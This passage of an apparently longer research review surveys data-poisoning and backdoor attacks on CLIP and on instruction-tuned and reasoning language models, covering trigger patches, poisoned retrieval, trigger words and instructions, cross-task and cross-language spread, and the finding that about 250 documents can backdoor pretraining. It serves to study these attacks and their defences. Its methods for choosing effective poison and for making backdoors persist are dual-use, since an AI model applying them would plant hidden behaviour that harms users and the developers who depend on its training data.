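The patch is the only thing the pictures share, so the model learns it as a shortcut to the class the captions mention, as an ordinary classifier would. Carlini and Terzis used a small checkerboard covering about half a percent of the image. They took captions only from the training set, so the attacker does not need to know which prompts the victim will use. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker could also put the patch on pictures whose captions already mention the class, which would make the poison clean-label.

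Carlini and Terzis tested poison rates of 0.0005%, 0.01% and 0.05% on CC-3M. Each model in this experiment could hold only one backdoor, so they needed 32 new models for each rate. The tests took almost 10,000 GPU-hours. At 0.01%, or 300 images, the backdoor succeeded about 50% of the time under zero-shot classification. It did not always carry over to a linear probe on the same network.

Later papers have tended to overstate this number. Huang and colleagues credit the attack with "an almost perfect attack success rate" when 0.01% of the data is poisoned. But Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) note in *BadCLIP* that success in the original results stayed below 80% even with 1,500 poisoned images, five times as many.

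Targeted attacks need far less poisoned data than backdoors because the model only has to memorise one picture, whereas a backdoor has to work on pictures the model has never seen.

### How the backdoor changes the embeddings

In one poisoned model, pairs of random images had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. When Carlini and Terzis added the patch to both images, the average rose to 0.78, about five standard deviations above normal. The image network grouped the patched images by the patch, largely regardless of what they showed.

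They then measured the attack by the size of this shift, the "backdoor z-score", which takes less compute because it needs only eight models per setting. It is a reasonable substitute, since two images are far more likely to get the same label when their embeddings are close. But patched images could in principle be close to one another without being closest to the attacker's class, so a high z-score doesn't guarantee success.

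The best placement for the patch depends on how many images the attacker poisons. With 75 poisoned images, a patch always placed in the top left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while randomly placed patches had almost no effect. Above about 300 images, random placement worked much better. It also produced a backdoor that responded to the patch anywhere in the picture, which would suit an attacker who can't control exactly where a sticker appears in a photograph.

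The patch could be very small. In images 224 pixels wide, a patch of 2 by 2 pixels had no effect, but one of 4 by 4 began to work. Patches larger than 16 by 16 brought no clear improvement.

Model size mattered more. A network with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. With 5 million, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. A larger network is more accurate on clean images but has more capacity to learn the patch.

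### Poisoning an image search

CLIP can also search for images by returning those whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of a typed query. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2023) tried to make queries about one thing return pictures of another. In their example, someone searches for a child playing with a dog and gets violent or hateful images.

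The attack poisoned the data used to fine-tune OpenAI's pretrained CLIP model for ten epochs. The two datasets were Flickr-PASCAL, which combines two collections of captioned photographs, and COCO, a larger set of the same kind. The attack added 125 poisoned pairs to Flickr-PASCAL, a rate of 0.08%, and 1,420 to COCO, or about 0.24%. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture and has no control over the training.

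One attack paired many captions about sheep with a single picture of an aeroplane. This poison has the same form as Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack, but it succeeds if new queries about sheep retrieve that picture. A harder attack used many aeroplane pictures and was meant to make queries about sheep retrieve aeroplane pictures that were not in the training data. The same attack on COCO used boats and dogs. The baseline for comparison was a search with randomly chosen queries.

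| Dataset | Query and wrong result | Wrong result in top 10, random queries (%) | Wrong result in top 10, after poisoning (%) | Average best rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep, one aeroplane picture | 3.2 | 96.8 | 79 and 2 |
| Flickr-PASCAL | Sheep, any new aeroplane picture | 20.0 | 93.6 | 51 and 2 |
| COCO | Boat, one dog picture | 3.6 | 78.4 | 154 and 13 |
| COCO | Boat, any new dog picture | 11.6 | 51.6 | 123 and 15 |

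The wrong pictures usually ranked near the top of the results but not first. On COCO, a picture of a dog was the first result for only 1.2% of queries about boats, a lower rate than for random queries. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before on both datasets.

Yang and colleagues also planted two such confusions at once, and this worked on both datasets. They then tried every pair of the 20 classes in Flickr-PASCAL and could confuse most of them, except when they tried to make other queries return pictures of people. Many photographs filed under other classes, such as chairs and televisions, also showed people. The clean data therefore contained far more pictures of people than the labels suggested, so the same amount of poison had less effect.

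The attack also worked across collections. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning on Visual Genome, a different set of captioned images, searches of the Flickr-PASCAL test pictures for sheep returned an aeroplane in the top five 88% of the time. This was about as often as when they poisoned Flickr-PASCAL itself.

To test whether the attack depends on moving the image embeddings or the text embeddings, they repeated the harder attack on Flickr-PASCAL with one of the two networks frozen. An aeroplane was in the top ten for 92.0% of queries about sheep when only the image network could change, and for 91.2% when only the text network could. The attack can therefore work through either network alone, as the loss function suggests. When both networks could change, the image embeddings moved further from those of a clean model than the text embeddings did.

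Which of CLIP's two networks the poisoning changes matters a great deal for zero-shot classification of one chosen photograph, but little for image search, where the attacker only wants the query to match the wrong picture.

### Triggers in the text

Until 2025, most backdoors for CLIP used a trigger in the image. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the trigger in the text, so that any query containing a certain word or sentence returns pictures of a class the attacker chose. The paper also tries to improve the captions used in targeted attacks on single images.

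They started from a weakness in the captions that earlier attackers had used. A caption that mentions a class usually also describes other things, which may have little to do with that class. A caption about a boat in a museum car park, for example, pulls an image partly towards museums and cars. Many classes also have too few suitable captions. In a collection of a million captions, over half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30.

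Yao and colleagues deal with both problems. Their method first estimates which words in each caption describe the background by looking for a shortened caption that still fits the picture but no longer resembles the class. It then ranks the captions by how well that background suits the class. A language generator, guided by the original picture, produces new captions from the highest-ranked ones, and the method keeps those that differ most from one another. The attacker runs the method on OpenAI's public CLIP model and needs no knowledge of the victim's model.

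The researchers trained victim models from scratch on 1 million image-text pairs from CC-3M and, separately, 1 million from YFCC. For the targeted attack, they chose 24 images and wrote 35 captions for each, so the poison for each image made up 0.0035% of the data, and all 24 sets together made up 0.084%. For the backdoor with a trigger word, they used 20 pictures of boats with five captions each, which made up 0.01% of the data. For comparison, they also ran a simpler version of each attack with unimproved captions. The targeted attack counts as successful if the chosen image gets the wrong label, and the backdoors if the first search result is a picture of a boat.

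| Attack | Training data | Simpler version (%) | Improved captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, one image | CC-3M | 62.5 | 95.8 |
| Targeted, one image | YFCC | 66.7 | 91.7 |
| Backdoor, trigger word | CC-3M | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| Backdoor, trigger word | YFCC | 50.5 | 70.6 |
| Backdoor, trigger sentence | CC-3M | 64.4 | 98.7 |
| Backdoor, trigger sentence | YFCC | 67.0 | 79.1 |

There were only 24 target images, so 95.8% means 23 successes and 62.5% means 15. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap is large. The attacks still partly worked when the researchers added existing defences. These results come from models much less capable than the ones people use. Without poisoning, their zero-shot accuracy was 33% after training on CC-3M and 11% after training on YFCC. The targeted attack lowered these to 32% and 9%.

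Text attacks are more or less realistic depending on how the attacker gets the captions into the dataset. Yao and colleagues argue that poisoned text survives better than poisoned images, because websites often compress or crop pictures, which can damage a visual trigger, but leave captions unchanged. Huang and colleagues consider images the more practical target. An attacker who buys expired domains, for instance, gains no control over captions. To poison the text, the attacker has to publish it before the dataset's makers collect their data, and hope they keep it.

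A trigger in the text is also more practical for attacking a search engine than a classifier. Anyone can type a search query, but in zero-shot classification the developer usually writes the prompts and would have no reason to include the attacker's trigger word.

### Two attacks called BadCLIP

Two groups independently named their attack BadCLIP. The one by Bai and colleagues works during prompt learning, which adapts CLIP to a task while keeping both of its networks frozen. In a handwritten prompt such as "a photo of a dog", a developer chooses the words around the class name. Prompt learning replaces those words with vectors, which an algorithm adjusts using a few labelled images, here 16 per class. Someone can then add a class by inserting its name, without any pictures of it.

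In this attack, a small extra network h looks at each image x and produces the vectors for the prompt, so the prediction depends on the image in two places:

p(c | x) = exp(cos(f(x), g(h(x), c)) / τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(f(x), g(h(x), k)) / τ).

The attacker trains h together with a trigger δ, a faint noise pattern that changes no pixel by more than 4 brightness steps. One part of the loss falls when images with the trigger get the attacker's class, and the other falls when clean images get the right class. The attacker adjusts the trigger alone for three epochs, then h and the trigger together for ten.

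Bai and colleagues tested the backdoor on 11 image datasets. They used half of each dataset's classes in prompt learning and kept the other half as unseen classes. The trigger worked on 99.5% of images from seen classes and 99.0% of images from unseen classes, so this backdoor also works on classes that weren't used in prompt learning. When they learned the prompts on ImageNet and tested them on the other ten datasets, the success rate was 100% on nine of them.

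The attack transfers to unseen classes because the extra network makes the prompts depend on the image. With prompts that stayed the same for every image, the success rate was 95.3% on seen classes but only 2.2% on unseen ones. The trigger could then only move the image embedding, and the pattern that the attacker found for the seen classes did not do this reliably for new ones. Image-dependent prompts let the trigger also move the text embedding of the attacker's class closer to the image embedding.

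"Unseen" here describes the images that the trigger affects. In the transfer tests, the attacker's target class is still the first class in the attacker's own training set. The results therefore show that the backdoor can make the model assign images of new classes to the target class, but they provide less evidence about whether it could make the model predict a class that played no part in the attack.

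*CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which studies how to detect such backdoors, supports the main result. Its separate run of the attack on ten datasets succeeded on 99.0% of images from seen classes and 96.7% from unseen ones. The lowest rate for unseen classes was 90.2%, on a dataset of textures.

A customer might notice that Bai and colleagues' prompts are less accurate on clean images of unseen classes, scoring 69.9% compared with 74.2% for ordinary CLIP with handwritten prompts. But CoCoOp, a similar method without an attack, also lost accuracy on these images, scoring 71.7%, so the drop would not look suspicious.

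This is not data poisoning in the strict sense, because the attacker runs the prompt learning, knows the pretrained model completely and hands the customer a finished product, like the dishonest contractor in Gu and colleagues' work on traffic signs.

The other *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a backdoor designed to survive when a user inspects a downloaded model or fine-tunes it on clean data. The attacker fine-tunes a clean pretrained CLIP on a dataset with some poisoned pairs. In the paper's example, the trigger makes the model classify images containing it as bananas.

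The attackers design the trigger before changing any weights, with two aims. First, the clean model should already place a picture with the trigger close to captions about bananas. The attackers' fine-tuning then barely changes the weights, which makes the backdoor harder to detect. Second, the picture's embedding should resemble those of real banana photographs and differ from those of other objects. A user who later fine-tunes on clean data will train the model on real bananas with correct captions. If the trigger's features are close to those of real bananas, this training does not push the model to unlearn the backdoor.

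Liang and colleagues report that their attack's success rate against defences based on fine-tuning was 45.3 percentage points higher than that of the leading earlier attacks. They assume the attacker controls training, but say the attack would also work if a victim downloaded the poisoned dataset and trained on it, because it uses CLIP's normal training method. Bai and colleagues classify the attack as data poisoning, while *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* groups both BadCLIPs with attacks that modify the training process.

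*BadCLIP++* (2026) also aims for a hidden and lasting backdoor. It reports near-perfect success at a poison rate of 0.3%, in tests on five architectures and against nineteen defences. Carlini and Terzis's simple patch worked half the time at one-thirtieth of that rate. The method also limits how the model's weights change during the attack, which an outsider who only supplies data could not do.

### From 3 million pairs to 400 million

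OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, over 130 times as many as CC-3M contains. Researchers rarely work at that size because it takes so much computing time. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU hours to train each model on CC-3M and 600 on YFCC. If training time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, one model trained on 400 million pairs would take at least 13,000 GPU hours, and 32 such models would take more than 400,000.

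Researchers tested the effect of scale by making the dataset smaller. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million. Above some threshold, the number of poisoned images seems to matter more than their share of the data, but the threshold may rise as the dataset grows. If 300 images were still enough at 400 million pairs, almost anyone could plant a backdoor. If attackers had to keep the rate at 0.01%, they would need 40,000 poisoned images. The experiments don't show which is closer to the truth.

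Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested a targeted attack on a much larger dataset, LAION-400M, and succeeded 60% of the time after replacing 1,000 images. They poisoned about 0.00025% of the data, not far from the 0.0001% that had worked 40% of the time on CC-3M and 20% of the time on YFCC. The attacks differ in their details, but together they suggest that poisoning a tiny share of the data is still enough at the scale of the original CLIP, even if the number of images has to grow from a handful to hundreds.

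Backdoors lack a comparable test. Larger experiments may exist, but the recent work on poisoned pretraining described here has not scaled up. Yao and colleagues used a third as many pairs as Carlini and Terzis had four years earlier. Bai and colleagues successfully attacked models trained on far more data, including two LAION-trained versions of OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP. But they attacked after pretraining, so the pretraining data did not dilute their poison.

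While testing a backdoor detector on clean data, Huang and colleagues found that CC-3M already contained an unintentional backdoor, a visual pattern that a model trained on the dataset had learned to connect with particular text. They found the same backdoor in a popular OpenCLIP model. A trigger can therefore get from ordinary web data into a model that people download, without an attacker choosing the pictures or captions.

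## Does poison spread to tasks a language model was not trained on?

To corrupt a task that a language model does zero-shot, an attacker has to poison other tasks and rely on the effect spreading.

Instruction tuning gives it a way to spread, because it trains one set of weights on many tasks at once. *TuBA* (2024) writes the training objective as

θ̂ = arg max over θ of Σ_D Σ_(x, y) in D log P(y | x; θ),

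where x is an instruction, y is the correct response and each D is one of the datasets (in this paper, one per language). A poisoned example in any dataset changes the same weights θ that the model uses for every other task.

Wei and colleagues found that training a model on many tasks improves its performance on tasks it was not trained on. Some of what the model learns, such as which words express approval, applies to many other tasks. A poisoned association can carry over in the same way. A model that learns from poisoned film reviews that a certain name signals approval may also rely on that name when it checks comments for threats. Or it may learn that the name matters only in film reviews, in which case the poison does not affect other tasks. Experiments have found both outcomes.

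### A name that always sounds positive

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model judge any text that mentions a trigger phrase, "James Bond" in most tests, as positive. "Positive" meant favourable in sentiment tasks and harmless in abuse-detection tasks. Their attacker could add 50 to 500 examples to a much larger training set but had no access to the model's weights.

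The obvious dirty-label poison is a hostile sentence about James Bond with the label "positive". To find out which sentences would do the most damage, the researchers could not use a method like MetaPoison, which needs too much computation for models with over 10 billion parameters. They worked out the answer for a much simpler model instead, a linear classifier that counts words and short phrases:

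p(positive | x) = σ(s), with s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here xᵢ is the number of times phrase i appears in the text, wᵢ is its weight, and σ turns the total s into a probability. For an example labelled "positive", the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight w_T is

∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + eˢ) = −x_T (1 − p).

Training moves the weight in the opposite direction, so each poisoned example raises w_T in proportion to x_T(1 − p). The best poison is therefore a text that contains the trigger many times and that the model rates as clearly negative. A sentence that contains the trigger once, and to which the model assigns a 90% probability of being positive, contributes 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A sentence that contains the trigger three times, with a probability of 10%, contributes 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, or 27 times as much.

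Wan and colleagues turned this into a score for ranking candidate texts:

φ(x) = Norm(count(x)) − Norm(p(positive | x)),

where count(x) is the number of mentions and Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across all the candidates. The probability comes from an instruction-tuned model that the attacker trains. To get candidates, the researchers replaced names in existing datasets with the trigger.

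Clean-label poison must be correctly labelled, so the researchers ranked only texts labelled "positive". Many of the top-scoring texts were mislabelled, since a model that classifies a "positive" text as negative is often correct. The researchers removed these by hand, and most of the remaining texts were only slightly positive.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of T5, an open language model from Google, with between 770 million and 11 billion parameters. They trained the models on ten datasets, half on sentiment and half on abusive language, and poisoned five of them. They then inserted the trigger into negative examples from 13 datasets that the models had not trained on, and counted how often the models classified these examples as positive. With dirty-label poison, the 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter models both misclassified nearly 100% of the examples, on average across the 13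 datasets. Accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change.

Clean-label poison was weaker. With 100 examples, it caused 55.6% of the triggered texts to be misclassified, compared with 92.8% for dirty-label poison. The clean-label rate rose to 71.6% with 200 examples and 77.6% with 400.

The 100 poison examples made up about 2% of the training set, which had only about 500 examples from each of the ten datasets. The test tasks were also closely related to the training tasks, whereas Wei and colleagues had withheld whole types of task. Four of the 13 test datasets concerned sentiment and nine concerned abuse, and the training data already included other datasets on toxicity and insults. The result shows that poison can spread from one sentiment or abuse dataset to another, which is less surprising than spreading to an unrelated task.

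This experiment also did not use strictly zero-shot prompting. The model had not been trained on examples from the 13 test datasets, but each prompt contained a definition of the task and two correct worked examples, which the researchers had not poisoned.

With 100 dirty-label examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts containing the trigger as the 770-million-parameter model. The 3-billion-parameter model already misclassified nearly all of them, and the 11-billion-parameter model did not do much worse. Larger models also learned the poisoned behavior in fewer passes through the data. Wan and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which is normally an advantage.

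The phrase "this talentless actor" also worked as a positive trigger, even though the model had presumably learned in pretraining that it is an insult. The attack could also make "James Bond" a negative trigger, with a success rate of 81%.

The scoring rule mainly helped the poison spread to other tasks. In a comparison where success rates were lower overall, randomly chosen dirty-label poison had a success rate of 83.8% on new sentiment datasets, compared with 69.2% for the highest-scoring poison. On new abuse datasets, the random poison had a success rate of 37.7%, compared with 70.7% for the highest-scoring poison.

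### Breaking any task

In a harder test of spread, Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared, whether translating, summarising or answering a question. They trained the model on up to 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others from categories absent from the training data.

The more effective version of the attack replaces the correct answer in each poisoned example with the trigger phrase itself. On held-out tasks, the poisoned models often produced a single character or nothing, rather than reliably repeating the phrase. Their outputs averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model. Scores fell by an average of 39.3 points when the trigger was present, but by only 20.0 points when the poisoned examples used a random word as the answer.

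How far the poison spread depended on how many tasks contained it. The researchers kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and divided them among different numbers of tasks:

| Tasks poisoned | Drop in score on held-out tasks (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 |
| 2 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 8.0 to 43.5, depending on the run |
| 36 | 42.9 to 46.0, depending on the run |

Inserting the trigger costs even an unpoisoned model 8.1 points, because a new name in a text can make the expected answer wrong. Poisoning two tasks therefore added almost nothing to the loss. A model trained on hundreds of poisoned examples in each of two tasks can learn that the trigger matters only in those tasks, but when 36 quite different tasks are poisoned, it is simpler to learn that the trigger matters everywhere. The number of poisoned examples per task made little difference, since five in each poisoned task still caused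 an average drop of 38.8 points.

Larger models were not more vulnerable to this attack. The 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0.

### Poison in the instruction

An attacker can also use the instruction as the trigger. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that does this without changing the inputs or the labels. For example, an attacker who wants a model to call every film review positive takes some reviews that really are positive and replaces only the instruction that comes with them. During training, the new instruction always appears with the answer "positive", so the model learns to give that answer whenever it sees the instruction, whatever the review says.

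The new instruction has to look normal to someone checking the data, yet differ enough from the original for the model to tell them apart. To write one, Xu and colleagues showed ChatGPT six reviews with reversed labels and asked what instruction could have led to those labels. They used it to poison 1% of the training examples in each of four datasets (between 32 and 77 examples). The datasets covered film reviews, hate speech, emotions in tweets and types of question.

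On FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google had already instruction-tuned, the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on average, ranging from 88.5% on tweets to 99.3% on film reviews. The best attack that altered the inputs rather than the instruction averaged 46.0%. Even replacing the instruction with an irrelevant question worked 80.4% of the time, but changing one word of the original instruction to a synonym worked only 12.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that instruction-tuned models attend more to the instruction than to the input.

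They then tested two kinds of transfer. In the first, they used the instruction written for film reviews to poison the other three datasets. This instruction worked better on all three than any attack on the inputs. Reusing it saves the attacker from writing a new instruction for each dataset, but the poison has not spread, because the attacker still has to poison each dataset.

The second kind does test whether poison spreads. Xu and colleagues took models poisoned on one of the four datasets and, without further training, gave them the poisoned instruction with inputs from 15 other datasets. These covered six types of task, including logical inference, working out what a pronoun refers to and sorting news by topic. The models often still gave the answer from the poisoned dataset. For example, a model that had learned to answer "yes" to whether a review was positive might also answer "yes"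 to whether one sentence follows from another. Xu and colleagues describe the success rates as high, but their 95.4% average covers only the four poisoned datasets, not these 15.

An answer counted as a success even if it made no sense for the new task. One poisoned dataset was for sorting questions into types, and its target answer was "abbreviation". Someone who asked for the topic of a news story and got "abbreviation" would notice something was wrong. "Yes" is harder to spot because it is a plausible answer to many questions.

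Differences between the experiments may explain why poison spread here but barely spread from two tasks in Wan and colleagues' study. Wan and colleagues poisoned two tasks out of 756, so their model had many clean tasks to learn from. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a single dataset, so it is unclear whether one poisoned dataset among thousands would have the same effect. Their trigger also replaced the whole instruction, so the model had less information about which task it was supposed to do.

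Their prompts contained no worked examples, so this test is closer to strict zero-shot use. When they added correct examples to prompts for a much larger model, the attack succeeded less often. The two examples in Wan and colleagues' prompts may therefore have made their attack less successful than it would be in zero-shot use.

The attack requires someone to give the model the poisoned instruction. An attacker who can write prompts can do this, but a developer who writes their own instructions is unlikely to use the same wording by chance. By contrast, anyone could set off Wan and colleagues' trigger by discussing the film character it uses.

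### Poison that stays on one task

Some attackers would prefer the poison not to spread, because odd behaviour on other tasks could reveal it. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that affect one task and need no trigger. For example, a poisoned model asked to write a poem from a title would mention a country or year that the attacker chose.

Researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with between 2 and 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples from another task. For each model, they tried 16 versions of the attack on poems, varying what the poems had to mention and how often. In its most effective version, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models, reaching 91.5% at its highest. The average success rate across all models and versions was 38.8%.

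Sun and colleagues then gave the poisoned models 50 tasks that were not in the training data. The poison generally hardly spread to these tasks. The attacker's content appeared in an average of 0.47% of the answers, though two models averaged above 1.3% and the worst single result was 6.6%.

The poison was only 1% of the training data, but it was all of the training data for the target task, so the model never saw a clean poem. The 1,000 clean examples came from other tasks and taught the model to leave the attacker's content out of those tasks. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that poison has to appear in many different tasks to spread widely.

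Within the target task, however, the models generalised beyond the poisoned examples. In one version of the attack, the poisoned poems could mention any year from a list of 56. The ten examples contained seven different years, but the models used an average of 39, and 82% of the years in their poems had not appeared in the poison. The models did not generalise in this way with the names of famous people. They mostly repeated two or three names from the poisoned examples, and the most effective version of that attack succeeded only 12.7% of the time.

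The attack was weaker on tasks that gave the model less freedom. Its average success rate was 38.8% on poems, 22.0% on stories based on a summary, and 12.3% on stories that had to include given facts. The rate also fell with longer outputs, from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000 in one set of tests on poems. Mentioning the attacker's content five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate.

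The training method mattered far more than model size, which made no consistent difference. These results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In a direct comparison, the attack averaged 43.1% with LoRA but only 4.7% when the researchers trained all the weights. They think the poison has less influence when the changes are spread across the whole model. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which may explain part of the gap.

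*Context is the Key* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers could choose whether a backdoor spread to other tasks in vision models that work out a task from an example. Given a noisy photograph, its cleaned-up version and a new noisy photograph, such a model cleans up the new one. One backdoor damaged only a chosen task and left others alone even when the trigger was present. Another damaged any task, including ones absent from training, and made performance up to 13 times worse. Access to 121 of 191,000 training samples was enough to plant a backdoor, but the attacker also had full access to the model and fine-tuned it. As in Wan and colleagues' tests, the prompts contained a worked example.

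### From one kind of reasoning to another

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them on public collections of questions, reasoning and answers, which gives attackers another place to put poison. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered only the reasoning and left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. In their example, poisoned reasoning about organic chemistry makes a model give biased recommendations when someone asks about online privacy, a subject absent from the training data.

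In tests on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the attack reached success rates above 70% on tasks that were not in the training data. The poisoned poems did not spread to other tasks in this way. Here the attacker works the unwanted content into the reasoning for a different task to make it carry over, whereas in *PoisonForge* the content belongs to the task itself. Training on the poisoned data also improved the models' scores on three reasoning benchmarks by 10% to 15%, so someone who tested the resulting model would have a reason to keep using it.

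Poisoning can also spread more easily in one direction than the other. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that gradually damages a model's reasoning as a user's requests include more of the trigger words. At first, the reasoning and the answer are both correct. The model then leaves out a necessary step, later includes a false step but still gives the right answer, and finally gets both the reasoning and the answer wrong. A program installed with the model counts the trigger words and adds a hidden marker to the input that selects the stage.

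The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on one reasoning dataset and tested them on others without further training. EntailmentBank asks a model to combine several statements in ordinary language to reach a conclusion. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter use simpler, artificial logic problems. The table gives the average share of answers that showed the intended kind of damage:

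| Trained on | Tested on | Missing step, right answer (%) | False step, right answer (%) | False reasoning, wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | EntailmentBank | 75.6 | 77.8 | 96.7 |
| EntailmentBank | PrOntoQA | 27.8 | 71.1 | 88.9 |
| EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | 10.0 | 75.6 | 93.3 |
| PrOntoQA | PrOntoQA | 95.2 | 93.3 | 99.0 |
| PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | 40.5 | 92.9 | 89.0 |
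| PrOntoQA | EntailmentBank | 49.5 | 31.0 | 50.5 |

The more severe damage carried over well from the richer task to the simpler ones and between the two simpler ones, but much less well from PrOntoQA to EntailmentBank. The mildest damage did not carry over reliably to any new dataset, perhaps because the model must identify which steps the new task needs before it can leave one out.

Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes. At the first stage, when the reasoning and answer should both be correct, the models got both right only 50% to 67% of the time on datasets they had not trained on. The rate was lowest for models trained on PrOntoQA and tested on EntailmentBank, so the 50.5% of wrong answers there is weak evidence that the backdoor carried over.

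An outsider could not carry out this attack just by supplying data, because the attacker must control both the fine-tuning and the software that passes requests to the model. Half of the 1,800 training examples contained damaged reasoning. The results show what a backdoored model can carry from one task to another, but not how much poisoned data an ordinary contributor would need to cause this.

### From one language to another

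The evidence is very mixed on whether poison spreads more easily between languages than between tasks. It might be expected to, because the task stays the same when only the language changes. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in *TuBA*, poisoning one or two languages in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data made the backdoor work in more than ten other languages, generally over 90% of the time.

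Success rates were much lower for other models. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) measured a success rate across languages of 71.6% for Google's Gemma 7B, but only 18.4% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 13.5% for Aya 8B, a model designed to work in many languages.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also reports its own tests on three models, with two poisoned languages, two ways of making the poison and two other languages for testing. The backdoor did not work in the unpoisoned languages in any of the 24 combinations, and making the poison sound more natural did not change this. The paper suggests that these models may not represent different languages similarly enough for a backdoor learned in one to work in another.

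## How much poison is needed, and does later clean training remove it?

The experiments on CLIP did not show whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. If the attacker needs a fixed share, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. If a fixed number is enough, the extra text gives no protection and may even help the attacker, since a developer who collects more of the web also collects more pages that strangers can write.

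The two forecasts differ greatly for language models. A common guideline, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data using documents of 1,680 tokens each, they would need about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one.

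Extra clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, which made them easier to poison in some of Wan and colleagues' tests. Early pretraining experiments could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of several sizes, but trained them all on the same number of tokens, so the two never varied separately. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that one of their attacks, which made a model write gibberish after a trigger, worked even at a rate of 0.001%.

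### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the two hypotheses against each other. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Because larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, the same 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

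To detect gibberish, the researchers gave each model 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the text and p is the probability of each one given those before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text is noticeably worse.

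The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, raising its perplexity by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the others. If the effect depended on the share of poison, the smallest model should have been the worst affected, because the poison made up the largest share of its training data.

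The researchers tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so 250 is not an exact threshold. The charts show that the backdoor starts working after a model has trained on between 100 and 250 of them.

In these runs, however, larger models were also trained on more text. The number of poisoned documents needed could look constant because two effects cancelled out, with the extra clean text weakening the poison and the larger model learning more from each poisoned document. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text. At each size, the backdoor took hold after about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of text. This is better evidence that clean data matters little, but it covers only a fourfold range of text, compared with about 22-fold between the smallest and largest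 models.

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on less than a tenth as many tokens as the three trillion in Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold in larger models, or whether it applies to more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code.

### Why extra clean text does so little

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, just as Gu and colleagues' clean digits never had the bright pixel, so adding more clean text provides almost no examples of the trigger followed by normal output to counteract the poison. More clean text can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights that the backdoor also uses.

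Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second behaviour, in which a trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they used Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and mixed in poison at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate.

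The amount of clean text the model had already trained on also made little difference. Four fully poisoned batches were enough to plant the backdoor, whether they came after 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

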